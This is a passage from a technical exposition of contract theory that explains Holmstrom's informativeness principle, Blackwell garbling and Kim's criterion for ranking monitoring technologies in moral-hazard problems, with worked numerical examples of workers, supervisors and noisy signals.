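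Signals that are evidence of shirking drop out of the sum because the employer already pays nothing after them and cannot pay less. She has to rely on rewards, so distinguishing excellent from satisfactory becomes much more valuable. Adding a third grade lowers the required payment from 20 to 16, whereas with an outside option of 3 it saved her only about 0.2. The worker is willing to participate in either case, because he keeps a rent of 2 with two grades and 1.2 with three.

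The same logic holds when effort is continuous. Azevedo and Wolff (2025), in *Broad Validity of the First-Order Approach in Moral Hazard*, show that a better outside option pushes the point where the floor starts to bind towards worse and worse evidence. They also describe a result of Hector Chade and Jeroen Swinkels for square-root utility, that once the floor is slack, the utility the agent gets is a linear function of the evidence. If the first-order approach is valid, the score replaces 1 − ℓₛ and the marginal cost of effort replaces c in the agency cost, so the required payment for effort a is

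(ū + c(a))² + c′(a)² / (variance of the score)

The formula gives the same average pay that Holmstrom found in his repairman example. At an effort of 0.5, the repairman's outside option and cost of effort add up to 1, his marginal cost is 1 and the variance of the score is 4. His utility is 2√t instead of √t, which divides the payment by four, so his average pay is (1 + 1/4)/4, or about 0.31.

If output is effort plus normally distributed noise, the variance of the score is one divided by the variance of the noise, so the formula would make the agency cost proportional to the noise variance. This is only an approximation, because the floor binds when output is low enough, however good the outside option is. The lower the output, the stronger the evidence of low effort, without limit. The approximation improves as the outside option rises, because the floor is less likely to bind.

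### Three rankings of the same technologies

Splitting the good report into two grades halves the extreme ratio, leaves the total variation distance unchanged and barely raises the variance:

| Contracting problem | What determines the result | Two grades | Three grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral worker, zero floor | Extreme ratio | 0.5: required payment 2c | 0.25: required payment 1.33c |
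| Same worker, cap on pay | Total variation distance | 0.4: smallest cap 2.5c | 0.4: smallest cap 2.5c |
| Utility √t, slack floor | Variance of the likelihood ratio | 1: agency cost c² | 1.05: agency cost 0.95c² |

Each of these features is a single number, so each gives a complete ranking. An employer who knows that her worker is risk neutral and cannot be fined can compare any two monitoring technologies by their extreme ratios, without knowing the worker's disutility of effort. She can likewise compare them by total variation distance if her only concern is the smallest workable cap, or by variance if the worker has square-root utility and the floor is slack under both technologies.

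But the three rankings can disagree. Of the two reports compared earlier, the stricter one has the better extreme ratio but a smaller total variation distance and a smaller variance.

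## The informativeness principle

Splitting good reports into two grades never made the employer worse off. No extra signal can raise the required payment, because she can always ignore the signal. The informativeness principle gives the condition under which an extra signal lowers the payment. Holmstrom proved it as Proposition 3 of his 1979 paper.

### The condition

Suppose that pay already depends on x, which may be output or any other signal, and that the principal can also observe y at no cost and write it into the contract. Holmstrom calls y valuable if some contract based on both x and y makes both sides strictly better off than the best contract based on x alone. He assumes that the agent is risk averse, with a cost of effort that is separate from his utility from money. He also assumes that the first-order approach is valid, that the agent has a single best effort level away from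 the ends of the range, and that effort changes the probabilities of outcomes smoothly without making any outcome impossible. Under these assumptions, y is valuable unless the joint probability of the two signals splits into two factors:

f(x, y | a) = g(x, y) h(x | a)

Effort appears only in h, which does not contain y. Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to effort removes g, so the score fₐ/f equals hₐ/h and is the same for every value of y. Anyone who knows x therefore learns nothing more about effort from y. In this case, x is a sufficient statistic for the pair (x, y), and Holmstrom calls y noninformative.

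*The Informativeness Principle Without the First-Order Approach* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2019) restates the result in terms of the required payment. For a given effort level, observing y lowers the payment if and only if the score at that level depends on y.

Jiang, in *Models of agency problems*, gives an example of a noninformative signal, in which y is x plus unrelated noise. In the running case, this could be a clerk's copy of the supervisor's report that is wrong a quarter of the time. The copy is evidence of effort if the employer has nothing else, but it adds no information if the employer also has the original. In the car insurance example, whether an accident happened is a sufficient statistic, so the size of the damage adds nothing. The average of several measurements can also be sufficient. If each measurement equals effort plus independent, normally distributed noise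 of known variance, the employer can base pay on the average and ignore the individual readings.

By contrast, suppose that a customer praises the worker's service with probability 0.5 if he works and 0.4 if he shirks, whatever the supervisor reports. When two signals are independent in this way, their scores add up, and the second adds no information only if its probabilities do not depend on effort. The customer's praise is therefore informative, though only slightly.

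### Why a noninformative signal is worthless

If a contract uses a noninformative y, the principal can replace the payments that vary with y, at each x, with a single payment that gives the agent their average utility. Once x is known, the probabilities of y do not depend on effort, so this average is the same whatever the agent did. Each action therefore gives him the same expected utility as it did under the original contract, and he chooses the same action.

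The new contract costs the principal less, because a risk-averse agent accepts a certain payment that is smaller than the average of an uncertain one. Suppose that the worker with square-root utility gets 6.5 units of utility if the clerk copies a good report correctly, which happens with probability 0.75, and 4.5 if the clerk miscopies it. The worker then gets 6 units on average, and the employer pays an average of 0.75 × 42.25 + 0.25 × 20.25 = 36.75, whereas giving the worker 6 units for certain costs 36.

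This half of the proof does not use the first-order approach, since the replacement leaves the agent's expected utility unchanged for every action. The argument also implies that the principal should not randomize pay, because a coin toss is a noninformative signal. Holmström notes in his Nobel lecture that randomizing can help if the agent's utility from money is not separate from his cost of effort.

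The clerk's copy becomes useful again if only the worker sees the original. Jiang describes a 1983 result of Dye's for this case, in which the worker observes x privately after he has acted and the principal observes only y. The best contract asks him to report x. It pays him a fixed amount if he reports a low x and an amount that depends on y if he reports a high one. He reports truthfully because after a high x he expects y to be good too and prefers to be paid on it, while after a low x he prefers the fixed payment. The principal needs y to induce a truthful report, and the report lets her remove some of the risk that y would otherwise impose on him.

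### Why a noisy signal still helps

The second half of the proof shows that even a very noisy signal is worth the risk it adds to pay, because the principal can make pay depend on the signal as weakly as she likes.

Start from the best contract based on x alone. If y is informative, then for some x one can divide the values of y into a favorable group and an unfavorable group, with average scores S₁ and S₂, where S₁ is higher than S₂. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of getting this x together with each group when the agent takes the target action. Now raise his utility by e/p₁ in the favorable case and lower it by e/p₂ in the unfavorable one, where e is small. This has three effects:

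- His expected utility does not change, since p₁ × e/p₁ − p₂ × e/p₂ = 0.
- His incentive to work rises by e(S₁ − S₂).
- The expected payment rises only in proportion to e². Pay was the same in both cases to begin with, so at first the money needed to raise his utility in one equals the money saved by lowering it in the other.

Each unit of incentive is worth μ to the principal, and μ is positive, so she gains μe(S₁ − S₂) and loses something proportional to e². Halving e halves the gain but cuts the loss to a quarter, so for small enough e the gain is larger. If x is continuous, she makes the change over a range of outputs instead of at a single one. She can then give part of the gain to the agent, making both better off. Holmstrom makes the same argument by adjusting money instead of utility.

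Suppose the worker gets 6 units of utility after a good report and 1 after a bad one, his outside option is worth 3, and his cost of effort is 2. The employer can use the customer's praise by adding e units after a good report if the customer praises him and subtracting e if she does not. If he works, praise and no praise are equally likely after a good report, so his expected utility stays the same. If he shirks, he gets a good report with probability 0.4 and then loses 0.2e on average, so shirking becomes less attractive by 0.08e. With μ equal to 4, this is worth 0.32e to the employer, while the added risk costs the employer 0.8e². At e = 0.1, the employer gains 0.032 and loses 0.008.

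The best contract uses the praise after both kinds of report:

| Report | Customer | Probability if he works | Probability if he shirks | Likelihood ratio | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Praise | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.4 | 37.3 |
| Good | No praise | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.6 | 33.0 |
| Bad | Praise | 0.1 | 0.24 | 2.4 | 5.8 |
| Bad | No praise | 0.1 | 0.36 | 3.6 | 0.03 |

The agency cost falls from 4 to 3.7. Nearly all the saving comes from the payments after a bad report. An agent seldom gets a bad report if he works, so varying his pay after one exposes him to little risk. If he shirks, he gets one 60% of the time.

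In *Risk Sharing and Incentives in the Principal and Agent Relationship* (1979), Shavell independently proved that an informative signal is valuable. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016) notes that he did not prove the converse, that a noninformative signal is worthless. According to Holmstrom, the argument based on small changes in pay goes back to a 1976 paper by Frøystein Gjesdal, which covered signals independent of output.

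Harris and Raviv had already studied imperfect monitors, but theirs caught any shirking with positive probability and did not depend on luck. Holmstrom objected that such a monitor is almost as good as seeing the action, because the principal can threaten a large enough penalty for being caught. His own result does not require such a monitor. He also showed that if the score varies continuously with the signals, the principal can gain by sorting y into just two categories, the same two for every x. He suggested this as a reason simple pass-or-fail provisions are so common.

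### The repairman and the second component

Holmstrom illustrated the principle by adding a second component to the repairman's machine. The original component still runs for an average time a, equal to the repairman's effort. The second is outside his control and runs for an independent, exponentially distributed time with mean k. The machine stops as soon as either component fails, and the owner observes the running time x. The question is how much it helps her to know which component failed.

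With the repairman's utility of 2√t, the wage equation becomes √t = λ + μ × score. His marginal cost of effort is 2a. Since the score averages zero, the first-order condition reduces to 2μ × (variance of the score) = 2a, so μ equals a divided by the variance of the score. The remaining task is to find that variance in each case.

If the owner does not know the cause, she has only x, which is exponentially distributed with mean m = a/(1 + a/k). Differentiating the logarithm of its density gives a score of (x − m)/a². The variance of x is m², so the variance of the score is m²/a⁴ = 1/[a²(1 + a/k)²]. Therefore

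μ = a³(1 + a/k)² when the cause is unknown.

If she does know the cause, the score is (x − a)/a² when the repairman's component failed and x/a² when the other one did. The second expression is always positive, because a failure of the other component shows that the repairman's was still running at time x. The variance of the score is now 1/[a²(1 + a/k)], so

μ = a³(1 + a/k) when the cause is known.

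Another unit of incentive therefore costs the owner 1 + a/k times as much when she cannot tell which component failed. The ratio is close to 1 when k is large, because the second component then hardly ever fails first. With effort a = ½ and k = 1, the ratio is 1.5.

The agency cost is μ²  times the variance of the score, or μa. Keeping effort at ½ and the repairman's outside option as before gives these results:

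| | μ | Average pay | Agency cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only his component can fail | 0.125 | 0.313 | 0.063 |
| Either can fail, cause known | 0.188 | 0.344 | 0.094 |
| Either can fail, cause unknown | 0.281 | 0.391 | 0.141 |

Knowing the cause lowers the agency cost by a third. The cost is still higher than in the first row because a failure of the second component still cuts short the test of the repairman's own work.

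When the cause of a failure is unknown, the best contract pays the repairman (1/8 + 9x/8)², where x is the running time. When the cause is known, it pays (1/8 + 3x/4)² if his component failed and (1/2 + 3x/4)² if the other one did. If the machine stops after a third of a unit of time, its average life, he gets 0.25 when the cause is unknown, 0.14 when his component failed and 0.56 when the other one did. After a long run, he gets more when the cause is unknown than in either of the other cases, because running time alone is weaker evidence and pay has to respond to it more strongly.

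### Signals about luck

The cause of a breakdown is some evidence of the repairman's effort, because his component is more likely to outlast the other one if he works harder. But a signal can be valuable even if effort doesn't affect it.

Suppose that two supervisors write the reports, one lenient and one strict, and that a coin toss decides which of them checks on the worker:

| Supervisor | Good report if he works | Good report if he shirks | Likelihood ratio, good report | Likelihood ratio, bad report |
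|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 4 |
| Strict | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.29 | 2.67 |

An employer who does not know which supervisor wrote the report faces the usual probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4. The supervisor's name alone is no evidence of effort, since each supervisor is as likely to write the report when the worker works as when the worker shirks. But a good report is stronger evidence of work if the strict supervisor wrote it, and a bad report is stronger evidence of shirking if the lenient one did. The likelihood ratio depends on the name as well as the report, so the name is informative in Holmstrom's sense.

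If the worker's outside option is worth 4, high enough that the floor doesn't bind, knowing the supervisor's name lowers the agency cost from 4 to 3.65. The employer pays the worker about 53 after a good report from the strict supervisor and 44 after one from the lenient supervisor. After a bad report, she pays about 9 if the supervisor is strict and 0.3 if the supervisor is lenient.

Holmstrom concluded that, in theory, there is no distinction between signals about actions and signals about luck, because output depends on both. Harris and Raviv prove the extreme case, in which the principal observes output and all the luck that went into it. She can then work out the action, so observing it directly would gain her nothing. In Holmstrom's farming example, a disaster destroys the whole crop. The harvest then provides no information about how hard the workers worked, so the loss should not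 reduce their pay beyond the share of the risk they would have borne anyway.

Other people's results can provide the same kind of information. Suppose that a salesman's sales equal his effort plus the state of the market, which affects all salesmen equally, plus his own luck. The market has a variance of 3 and each salesman's luck has a variance of 1, all normally distributed. His sales alone therefore measure his effort with a noise variance of 4. If the employer could observe the market, she could subtract its effect and reduce that variance to 1. She can't observe it, but she can estimate it from his colleagues' sales because she knows how hard their contracts make them work.

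Using one colleague's sales to best estimate the market reduces the noise variance to 1.75, and using ten colleagues' sales reduces it to about 1.1. When the outside option is high enough, the agency cost is roughly proportional to this variance, so even one colleague's sales cut it by more than half. With one colleague, it is best for her to subtract only three quarters of the difference between his sales and their expected level, because his sales also reflect his own luck.

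Economists call this relative performance evaluation. As Magill and Quinzii (2006) recount, Holmström and Mookherjee showed in the early 1980s that when a common shock affects several agents, each agent's best contract depends on the others' performance. Under suitable assumptions, including normally distributed shocks, the average of the others' results contains all their information about the shock. In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), Holmström also concluded that competition among agents is useful only for extracting information. If the market in the example never varied, the colleagues' sales would be uninformative, and a prize for the best salesman would only make each salesman's pay depend on the others' luck.

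The informativeness principle conflicts with one reading of the controllability principle, an old accounting rule that a person's pay should depend only on what he can control. A salesman does not control his colleagues' sales, so on this reading they should not affect his pay. Holmström argues that a firm should pay him on the most informative measure available. His own sales already depend on a market he does not control, and taking his colleagues' sales into account makes his pay depend less on that market.

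The argument assumes that the agent decides only how hard to work. Holmström warns that filtering luck out of pay can do harm when the agent also makes other decisions. An oil executive whose pay did not respond to the oil price would have too little reason to consider the price when deciding how much to invest. Comparing the performance of people who work together can also discourage them from helping each other or encourage them to collude.

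### What the principle leaves out

The principle compares a set of signals with a larger set that contains it. The employer can therefore use it to conclude that the supervisor's report together with the customer's opinion is better than the report alone. She cannot use it to choose between the supervisor and another inspector if each one's reports contain information that the other's lack. Comparing two such monitoring technologies requires a different method.

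The principle also does not give the size of the gain. Using the customer's praise saves the employer about 0.3 on a required payment of 29, so if collecting customers' opinions cost her 0.5 per worker, she would do better without them. Edmans and his coauthors point out that because information is costly, the principal needs to know what determines its benefits before she invests in it. Holmstrom's paper gives only an upper limit on the gain, which is the value of observing the action itself. For a given action, this value is the agency cost, which can be close to zero when Mirrlees's extreme punishments are available.

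Even a free, informative signal may be useless if the principal can choose only from a restricted set of contracts. Holmstrom mentions contracts in which pay must be a linear function of the signals. Such a restriction may rule out the small change in pay that would exploit the signal.

Without costs or restrictions, the best contract depends on every signal that adds any information about effort. In 1979, Holmström regarded this as a point in the theory's favor, since real contracts often contain detailed provisions for strikes, accidents and natural disasters. In the slides for his Nobel lecture, he listed it as a drawback because it makes the model's contracts too sensitive to information.

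Holmstrom suggested, as a rough guide, that a signal is more valuable the more it makes the score vary. This is exact for a worker with square-root utility and a floor that does not bind. But he thought the idea would be difficult to formalize for agents in general, and believed that one could compare signals at that level only by a criterion that the statistician David Blackwell had published in 1951.

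## Comparing whole monitoring technologies

Blackwell's criterion can compare two monitoring technologies even when neither includes the other. One ranks above the other if adding noise that doesn't depend on the agent's action to its signals would reproduce the other's signal probabilities for each action. Economists call adding such noise garbling, and the resulting ranking the Blackwell order.

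### Garbling as a matrix product

Take the clerk who miscopies the supervisor's report a quarter of the time. His copy was worthless to an employer who also had the original, but suppose she can now have only one of the two. Following Xia, write the original report as a matrix E whose entries are probabilities. Here each row is an action and each column a signal. The clerk's errors form a second matrix, G, with a row for each original and a column for each copy. Its rows are (0.75, 0.25) after a good original and (0.25, 0.75) after a bad one. The copy's probabilities are the product of the two:

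E′ = EG

| | Original good | Original bad | Copy good | Copy bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Shirks | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

For example, a man who works gets a good copy with probability 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65. In general, one technology is a garbling of another if some matrix G, with no negative entries and rows that sum to one, turns the second into the first. G need not be square. Merging the excellent and satisfactory grades of the three-grade report is a garbling in which G has three rows and two columns.

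In Xia's model, each row of E corresponds to a result instead of an action. The signal probabilities for an action are pE, where p is the row of result probabilities under that action. If noise turns E into EG, the signal probabilities become pEG, so a garbled report on the result is also a garbled report on the action.

The criterion compares only probabilities, so the second signal does not have to be an actual copy. Suppose an inspector makes her own visits and her reports have the same probabilities as the copy, 0.65 and 0.45. If her errors are unrelated to the supervisor's, her report adds information to his, and by the informativeness principle the employer would like to have both. But if the employer can have only one, she should choose the supervisor's. Xie (2015), in *Information, Risk Sharing and Incentives in Agency Problems*, makes this point by imagining an artificial signal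 derived from the first signal but with the same probabilities as the second. The first signal is better than the artificial one, which is exactly as useful to the employer as the second.

### Why garbling never lowers the required payment

Suppose the worker's utility is the square root of his pay, effort lowers it by 2, and his outside option gives him 5. Working raises the chance of a good copy by only 0.2, so an employer who observes only the copy must make his utility from pay 10 units higher after a good copy than after a bad one to get him to work. Her cheapest contract gives him 10.5 units after a good copy and 0.5 after a bad one, and costs her 71.75 on average.

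She now sees the original instead. The old contract would have given the worker an average of 0.75 × 10.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 8 units after a good original and 3 units after a bad one. She can give him these amounts for certain by paying 64 after a good original and 9 after a bad one. He still expects 7 units from pay if he works and 5 if he shirks, so his choice does not change. But her expected payment falls to 0.8 × 64 + 0.2 × 9 = 53. The first-best cost is 49, so the agency cost falls from 22.75 to 4.

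The general proof uses the same replacement as the proof that a noninformative signal is worthless. Let x be the finer signal, y the garbled one and g(y | x) the probability that the noise turns x into y. Start from any contract t(y) that induces the target action. For each x, calculate the agent's average utility from it,

v(x) = Σ_y g(y | x) u(t(y))

and replace the contract with a sure payment worth v(x). Since f(y | a) = Σₓ f(x | a) g(y | x), the agent's expected utility from pay is unchanged for every action:

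Σₓ f(x | a) v(x) = Σ_y f(y | a) u(t(y))

Both constraints therefore still hold. Since the new contract only removes risk from the agent's pay, it costs no more than the old one. Each new payment also lies between the lowest and highest of the payments it replaces, so it satisfies any floor or cap that the old contract did.

Gjesdal, in *Information and Incentives* (1982), and Grossman and Hart first proved this result. It does not depend on the first-order approach, but it requires the agent's utility to be separable in money and effort, because v(x) has to be worth the same to him whatever action he took. Gjesdal showed that the ranking can fail when the agent's attitude to risk depends on his action.

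If the worker is risk neutral, replacing a gamble with its average saves nothing, but the finer signal still helps. Take the worker with no savings whose effort costs 20. An employer who sees only the copy pays 100 when it is good, which averages 65. The equivalent contract based on the original report pays 75 after a good report and 25 after a bad one, which also averages 65. But the 25 rewards a report that the employer knows is evidence of shirking. The employer does better to pay 50 after a good report and nothing after a bad one, which averages 40.

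The rankings by extreme ratio, total variation distance and variance of the likelihood ratio never conflict when one technology is a garbling of the other, though they can for other pairs. Here the original is better than its garbling on all three measures. Its extreme ratio is 0.5 against 0.69, its total variation distance is 0.4 against 0.2, and the variance of its likelihood ratio is 1 against 0.18.

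### Kim's criterion

Blackwell's order ranks experiments for anyone who might use them to make any decision, but an employer uses hers for one purpose. Demougin and Fluet (1998), in *Mechanism Sufficient Statistic in the Risk-Neutral Agency Problem*, explain that a statistician tries to estimate something he cannot observe, while a principal tries to control an action. They credit this observation to Kim (1995), who used it in *Efficiency of an Information System in an Agency Model* to find a less demanding condition than Blackwell's.

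Kim's condition concerns the score, fₐ/f. When the agent takes the target effort, the score is a random variable with an average of zero, and its distribution depends on the technology. If the first-order approach is valid and the principal is risk neutral, technology A costs her no more than technology B when the distribution of A's score is a mean-preserving spread of B's. It is such a spread if replacing each value of B's score with a gamble that averages to that value can produce A's distribution.

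The condition involves only the score because of the wage equation, 1/u′(t) = λ + μ × score. The principal pays the agent the same wage for any two signals with the same score, so once she knows the score, she has no further use for the signal.

A spread helps because the principal can adjust the payment to each signal. Let k = λ + μ × score be the value to her of a unit of the agent's utility after a given signal, counting its effect on both constraints. She chooses the payment t that maximizes k·u(t) − t, and V(k) is that maximum. For any fixed t, k·u(t) − t is a straight line in k. V is the highest of these lines at each k, so it is convex, and spreading k out around its average raises the average of V. A buyer gains from fluctuating prices for the same reason, because she can buy more when the price is low and less when it is high.

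Fagart and Sinclair-Desgagné (2002), in *Auditing Policies and Information Systems in Principal-Agent Analysis*, turn this into a proof. Take λ and μ from the best contract under A. Any contract under B that satisfies the two constraints must cost at least

λ(ū + c(a)) + μc′(a) − (average of V under B)

because the constraints make the average of k·u(t) at least as large as the first two terms, and the average of k·u(t) − t cannot exceed the average of V. Under A, the best contract costs exactly the corresponding amount, with the average of V taken under A. That average is at least as high as under B, so no contract under B can be cheaper than the best one under A. The argument needs the first-order approach to be valid only under A. Any further incentive constraints under B could only make B more expensive.

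With square-root utility and a slack floor, V(k) is k²/4. Its average depends only on the variance of the score (the Fisher information), so the variance alone was enough to rank technologies in that case. Other utility functions give V a different shape, and then a higher variance does not guarantee a lower payment. A mean-preserving spread raises the average of every convex function, so we can apply Kim's criterion without knowing the agent's utility function.

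It also ranks every pair that Blackwell's does. The score of a garbled signal is the average score of the original signals that could have produced it, so the original scores are a spread of the garbled ones. Likelihood ratios average in the same way in the example of the clerk's copy. If the worker works, a good copy comes from a good original 12 times out of 13, so the copy's likelihood ratio is 12/13 × 0.5 + 1/13 × 3 = 0.69.

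Kim's criterion guarantees that A costs no more than B, but the two may cost the same. In the 1998 model of Demougin and Fluet, the agent is risk neutral, his losses are limited, and there are finitely many possible signals. When the limit binds, the highest score takes the place of the extreme ratio, and the principal has to pay c′(a) divided by that score, minus what the agent can lose. A spread can't lower the highest score, but one that only separates middling signals doesn't raise it either, so the principal saves nothing.

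The principal's risk neutrality also matters. Xie finds that a risk-averse principal who cannot contract on output also wants signals informative about output, because they let her share output risk with the agent.

### The same condition as a pass-fail test

Fluet and Demougin (2001), in *Ranking of information systems in agency models*, give an equivalent condition, based on how sensitive a cumulative distribution is to effort. One can picture it using pass-fail tests, in which the signals with the lowest scores fail. The cutoff is set so that a chosen percentage of agents who take the target effort would fail. A test's sensitivity is how fast the chance of failing drops as effort rises. Technology A ranks above B if its tests are at least as sensitive as B's at every failure rate.

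The two conditions are equivalent because effort changes the probability of a group of signals at a rate equal to the sum (or integral) of f × score over the group. For the lowest tenth of signals, this rate is one tenth of their average score. Spreading the scores out lowers or leaves unchanged the average score of the lowest fraction, whatever its size. Conversely, if that average is at least as low under A as under B for every size of fraction, A's scores are a spread of B's.

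### Normal noise and Laplace noise

Suppose the signal x is effort a plus normally distributed noise with variance σ². The score is (x − a)/σ², which is normal with variance 1/σ². Less noise therefore spreads the scores out, so Kim's criterion ranks the less noisy signal higher. Blackwell's criterion does too, since adding independent normal noise to the more precise signal can raise its variance to that of the other.

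A signal with Laplace noise has the density (1/2b)exp(−|x − a|/b), which has a sharp peak at x = a and falls off exponentially on both sides. Unlike a normal signal's score, its score takes only two values, 1/b when x is above a and −1/b when x is below it. The best contract therefore has only two levels of pay, one for results above the target effort and one for results below it, no matter how far above or below they are.

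Suppose the employer likewise records only whether the normal signal is above or below the target effort. The score of each half is the average of the normal scores in it, which is about 0.798/σ above the target and −0.798/σ below. (The constant is √(2/π), the average absolute value of a standard normal variable.) If σ = 0.798b, these averages equal the Laplace scores. The full normal scores are a spread of these averages, so the normal signal ranks above the Laplace one. If σ is smaller, the averages lie further apart and the ranking still holds. If σ is larger, the ranking fails, because the normal signal has a lower average absolute score than the Laplace one, and a spread can't reduce that average.

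The pass-fail version gives the same cutoff. With b = 1, the chance of failing drops at these rates as effort rises:

| Failure rate at the target effort | Laplace, b = 1 | Normal, σ = 0.75 | Normal, σ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.44 |

The rates are symmetric, so a failure rate of 75% gives the same figures as 25%. The normal signal with σ = 0.75 is more sensitive than the Laplace signal at every failure rate. With σ = 0.9 it is more sensitive at extreme failure rates but less sensitive at middling ones, so the two signals are unranked, even though the Laplace noise has the larger standard deviation, 1.41. The choice between them depends on the contracting problem. For a worker with square-root utility and an outside option so good that the floor rarely binds, the normal signal is cheaper. For a risk-neutral worker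 whose pay must lie between zero and a cap, the Laplace signal works with a smaller cap, because it gives more incentive when every result above the target earns the full cap.

Blackwell's criterion doesn't rank the normal and Laplace signals, however small σ is. The chance that the Laplace signal falls below a fixed level y decreases with effort at a rate equal to the Laplace density at y, and this rate has a kink where effort equals y. If the Laplace signal were a garbling of the normal one, that chance would be an average of fixed probabilities weighted by a normal density centered on effort. It would then vary smoothly with effort, so its rate of change would have no kink. The normal signal isn't a garbling of the Laplace signal either, because any such garbling has scores between −1/b and 1/b, while normal scores are unbounded.

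That lack of a limit creates a difficulty for Kim's criterion as well. If the agent's utility can fall without limit and nothing restricts the fines, the contracts Mirrlees described can approach the first-best cost but never reach it, so no contract is optimal. Hart and Holmstrom warn that this can happen even in simple examples. The proof takes λ and μ from the best contract under A, so that contract must exist. Without limits on fines, even a very noisy normal signal would beat any Laplace signal.

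Xie avoids the problem by bounding payments above and below, as does Chen (2025) in *Ranking Statistical Experiments via the Linear Convex Order and the Lorenz Zonoid*. The rest of the argument still holds because V, now the highest of the lines for the permitted payments, remains convex.

### When there are only two actions

With two actions, the likelihood ratio replaces the score, and the two criteria coincide. A garbling always implies a spread, as the clerk's copy showed, and in this case the converse also holds.

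Suppose we know only the distributions of the likelihood ratios for a man who works. The first technology gives 0.5 with probability 0.8 and 3 with probability 0.2. The second gives 0.69 with probability 0.65 and 1.57 with probability 0.35. The first is a spread of the second, and the gamble that replaces 0.69 gives 0.5 with probability 12/13. The ratios 0.5 and 0.69 therefore occur together with probability 0.65 × 12/13 = 0.6. Dividing by 0.8 gives the probability of 0.69 after a signal of 0.5, which is 0.75, the clerk's chance of copying a good report correctly. The same calculation for the other signals gives the rest of G.

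By construction, this noise reproduces the second technology's probabilities when the agent works. It also reproduces them when he shirks, because the probability of a signal under shirking is its probability under work times its likelihood ratio, and each gamble averages to the ratio it replaces.

With continuous effort, the same construction yields noise that reproduces the second technology's probabilities and their rates of change at the target effort, but not necessarily at effort levels further away. Kim's criterion is in effect Blackwell's criterion applied to just two actions, the target effort and one arbitrarily close to it. According to Xie, the economic reason is that under the first-order approach, the principal has to deter only small deviations from the target effort. With suitable noise, the normal signal with σ = 0.798b matches the Laplace signal near the target, which is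 enough for Kim's criterion, but not further away.

The criteria also coincide if effort only changes the weights in a mixture of two fixed distributions, provided the weights are the same under both technologies. Each effort level then amounts to randomizing between two actions, so noise that turns one technology's signal into the other's for those two actions does so for every effort level. Chen reports that Hart and Holmstrom regarded this as the main case in which the first-order approach is valid. If so, Kim's criterion would seldom rank a pair that Blackwell's does not. Azevedo and Wolff have since found that the approach is valid much more broadly, so there may be more pairs, like the normal and Laplace signals, that only Kim's criterion ranks.

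## Why many monitoring technologies cannot be ranked

Some pairs of technologies that Blackwell's criterion leaves unranked cannot be ranked by any general criterion, because which one is cheaper depends on the contracting problem. The two noisy measures in Xia's example of the left-or-right project are such a pair. As before, the worker chooses the probability a of the right outcome at a cost of a², and the firm wants a = 1. The first measure, E₁, always gives a signal, which is correct 70% of the time. The second, E₂, gives a signal only half the time, but that signal is correct 80% of the time.

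With full effort the outcome is certain to be right, and with no effort it is certain to be left. The likelihood ratio of a signal is therefore its probability after left divided by its probability after right:

| Measure | Signal | Probability if right | Probability if left | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E₁ | Right | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.43 |
| E₁ | Left | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.33 |
| E₂ | Right | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
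| E₂ | Silent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| E₂ | Left | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4 |

E₂ is not a garbling of E₁, because E₂ can produce more extreme evidence than E₁ and adding noise cannot make evidence more extreme. E₁ is not a garbling of E₂ either, because noise cannot increase the total variation distance, which is 0.3 under E₂ and 0.4 under E₁.

### The same two measures in four jobs

To choose a = 1, the worker needs at least 2 more units of expected utility from pay if the outcome is right than if it is left. What this costs the firm depends on his attitude to risk, his outside option and the limits on pay:

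| Worker and limits on pay | Required payment, E₁ | Required payment, E₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Risk neutral, zero floor | 3.5 | 2.67 |
| Risk neutral, zero floor, cap of 6 | 3.5 | Cannot induce a = 1 |
| Utility √t, zero floor, outside option 0 | 17.5 | 17.78 |
| Utility √t, zero floor, outside option 5 | 41.25 | 39.56 |

Xia calculates the costs in the first and third rows, and the other two rows follow from the formulas for a cap on pay and for a slack floor.

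Without a cap, E₂ is cheaper for a risk-neutral worker because its report of right has the lower likelihood ratio.

A cap of 6 on the bonus reverses the ranking, because E₂ requires a bonus of 6.67, while 5 is enough under E₁. With the cap, the most incentive the firm can provide under E₂ is 6 × 0.3 = 1.8 units, and the agent chooses a = 0.9.

With square-root utility and an outside option of zero, E₁ is again cheaper, but only slightly. The firm gives the worker 5 units of utility with probability 0.7 under E₁ and 6.67 units with probability 0.4 under E₂. The worker's rent is smaller under E₂ because he expects 2.67 units of utility instead of 3.5. But 6.67 units cost the firm 44.4 in money, compared with 25 for 5 units, so its expected payment is 17.8 under E₂ and 17.5 under E₁.

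A good outside option makes E₂ the cheaper measure again. The worker now needs 6 units of utility from pay on average, 5 to match his outside option and 1 to cover his effort, so the firm has room to cut his pay after bad evidence. A report of left from E₂ is the strongest evidence in the table, and a worker who makes full effort gets it only a tenth of the time. Under E₂, the firm pays 53.8 after right, 36 after no report and 0.4 after left. Under E₁, it pays 56.3 after right and 6.3 after left. The agency cost is 3.56 under E₂ and 5.25 under E₁.

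These agency costs are the same for any outside option above about 4.34, where the pay floor does not bind under either measure. E₂ is the cheaper measure once the outside option exceeds about 3.03. Xia leaves the outside option out of the comparisons, reasoning that the firm can always match it with a lump sum. But for a risk-averse worker with a floor on his pay, the lump sum also allows penalties that the floor had ruled out, so the outside option can decide which measure is cheaper. Xia's theorems are unaffected, because their proofs also work with a nonzero outside option.

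### Why one reversal is enough

In a fully specified contracting problem, one can rank any two technologies by calculating the payment required under each. A ranking meant to hold for every problem can include only the pairs that come out in the same order in all of them. A single reversal excludes a pair, even one as small as the difference between 17.5 and 17.78. The firm already knows all the probabilities for E₁ and E₂, so studying them more closely would not help it choose between them. It needs to know more about the worker and about what it can pay him.

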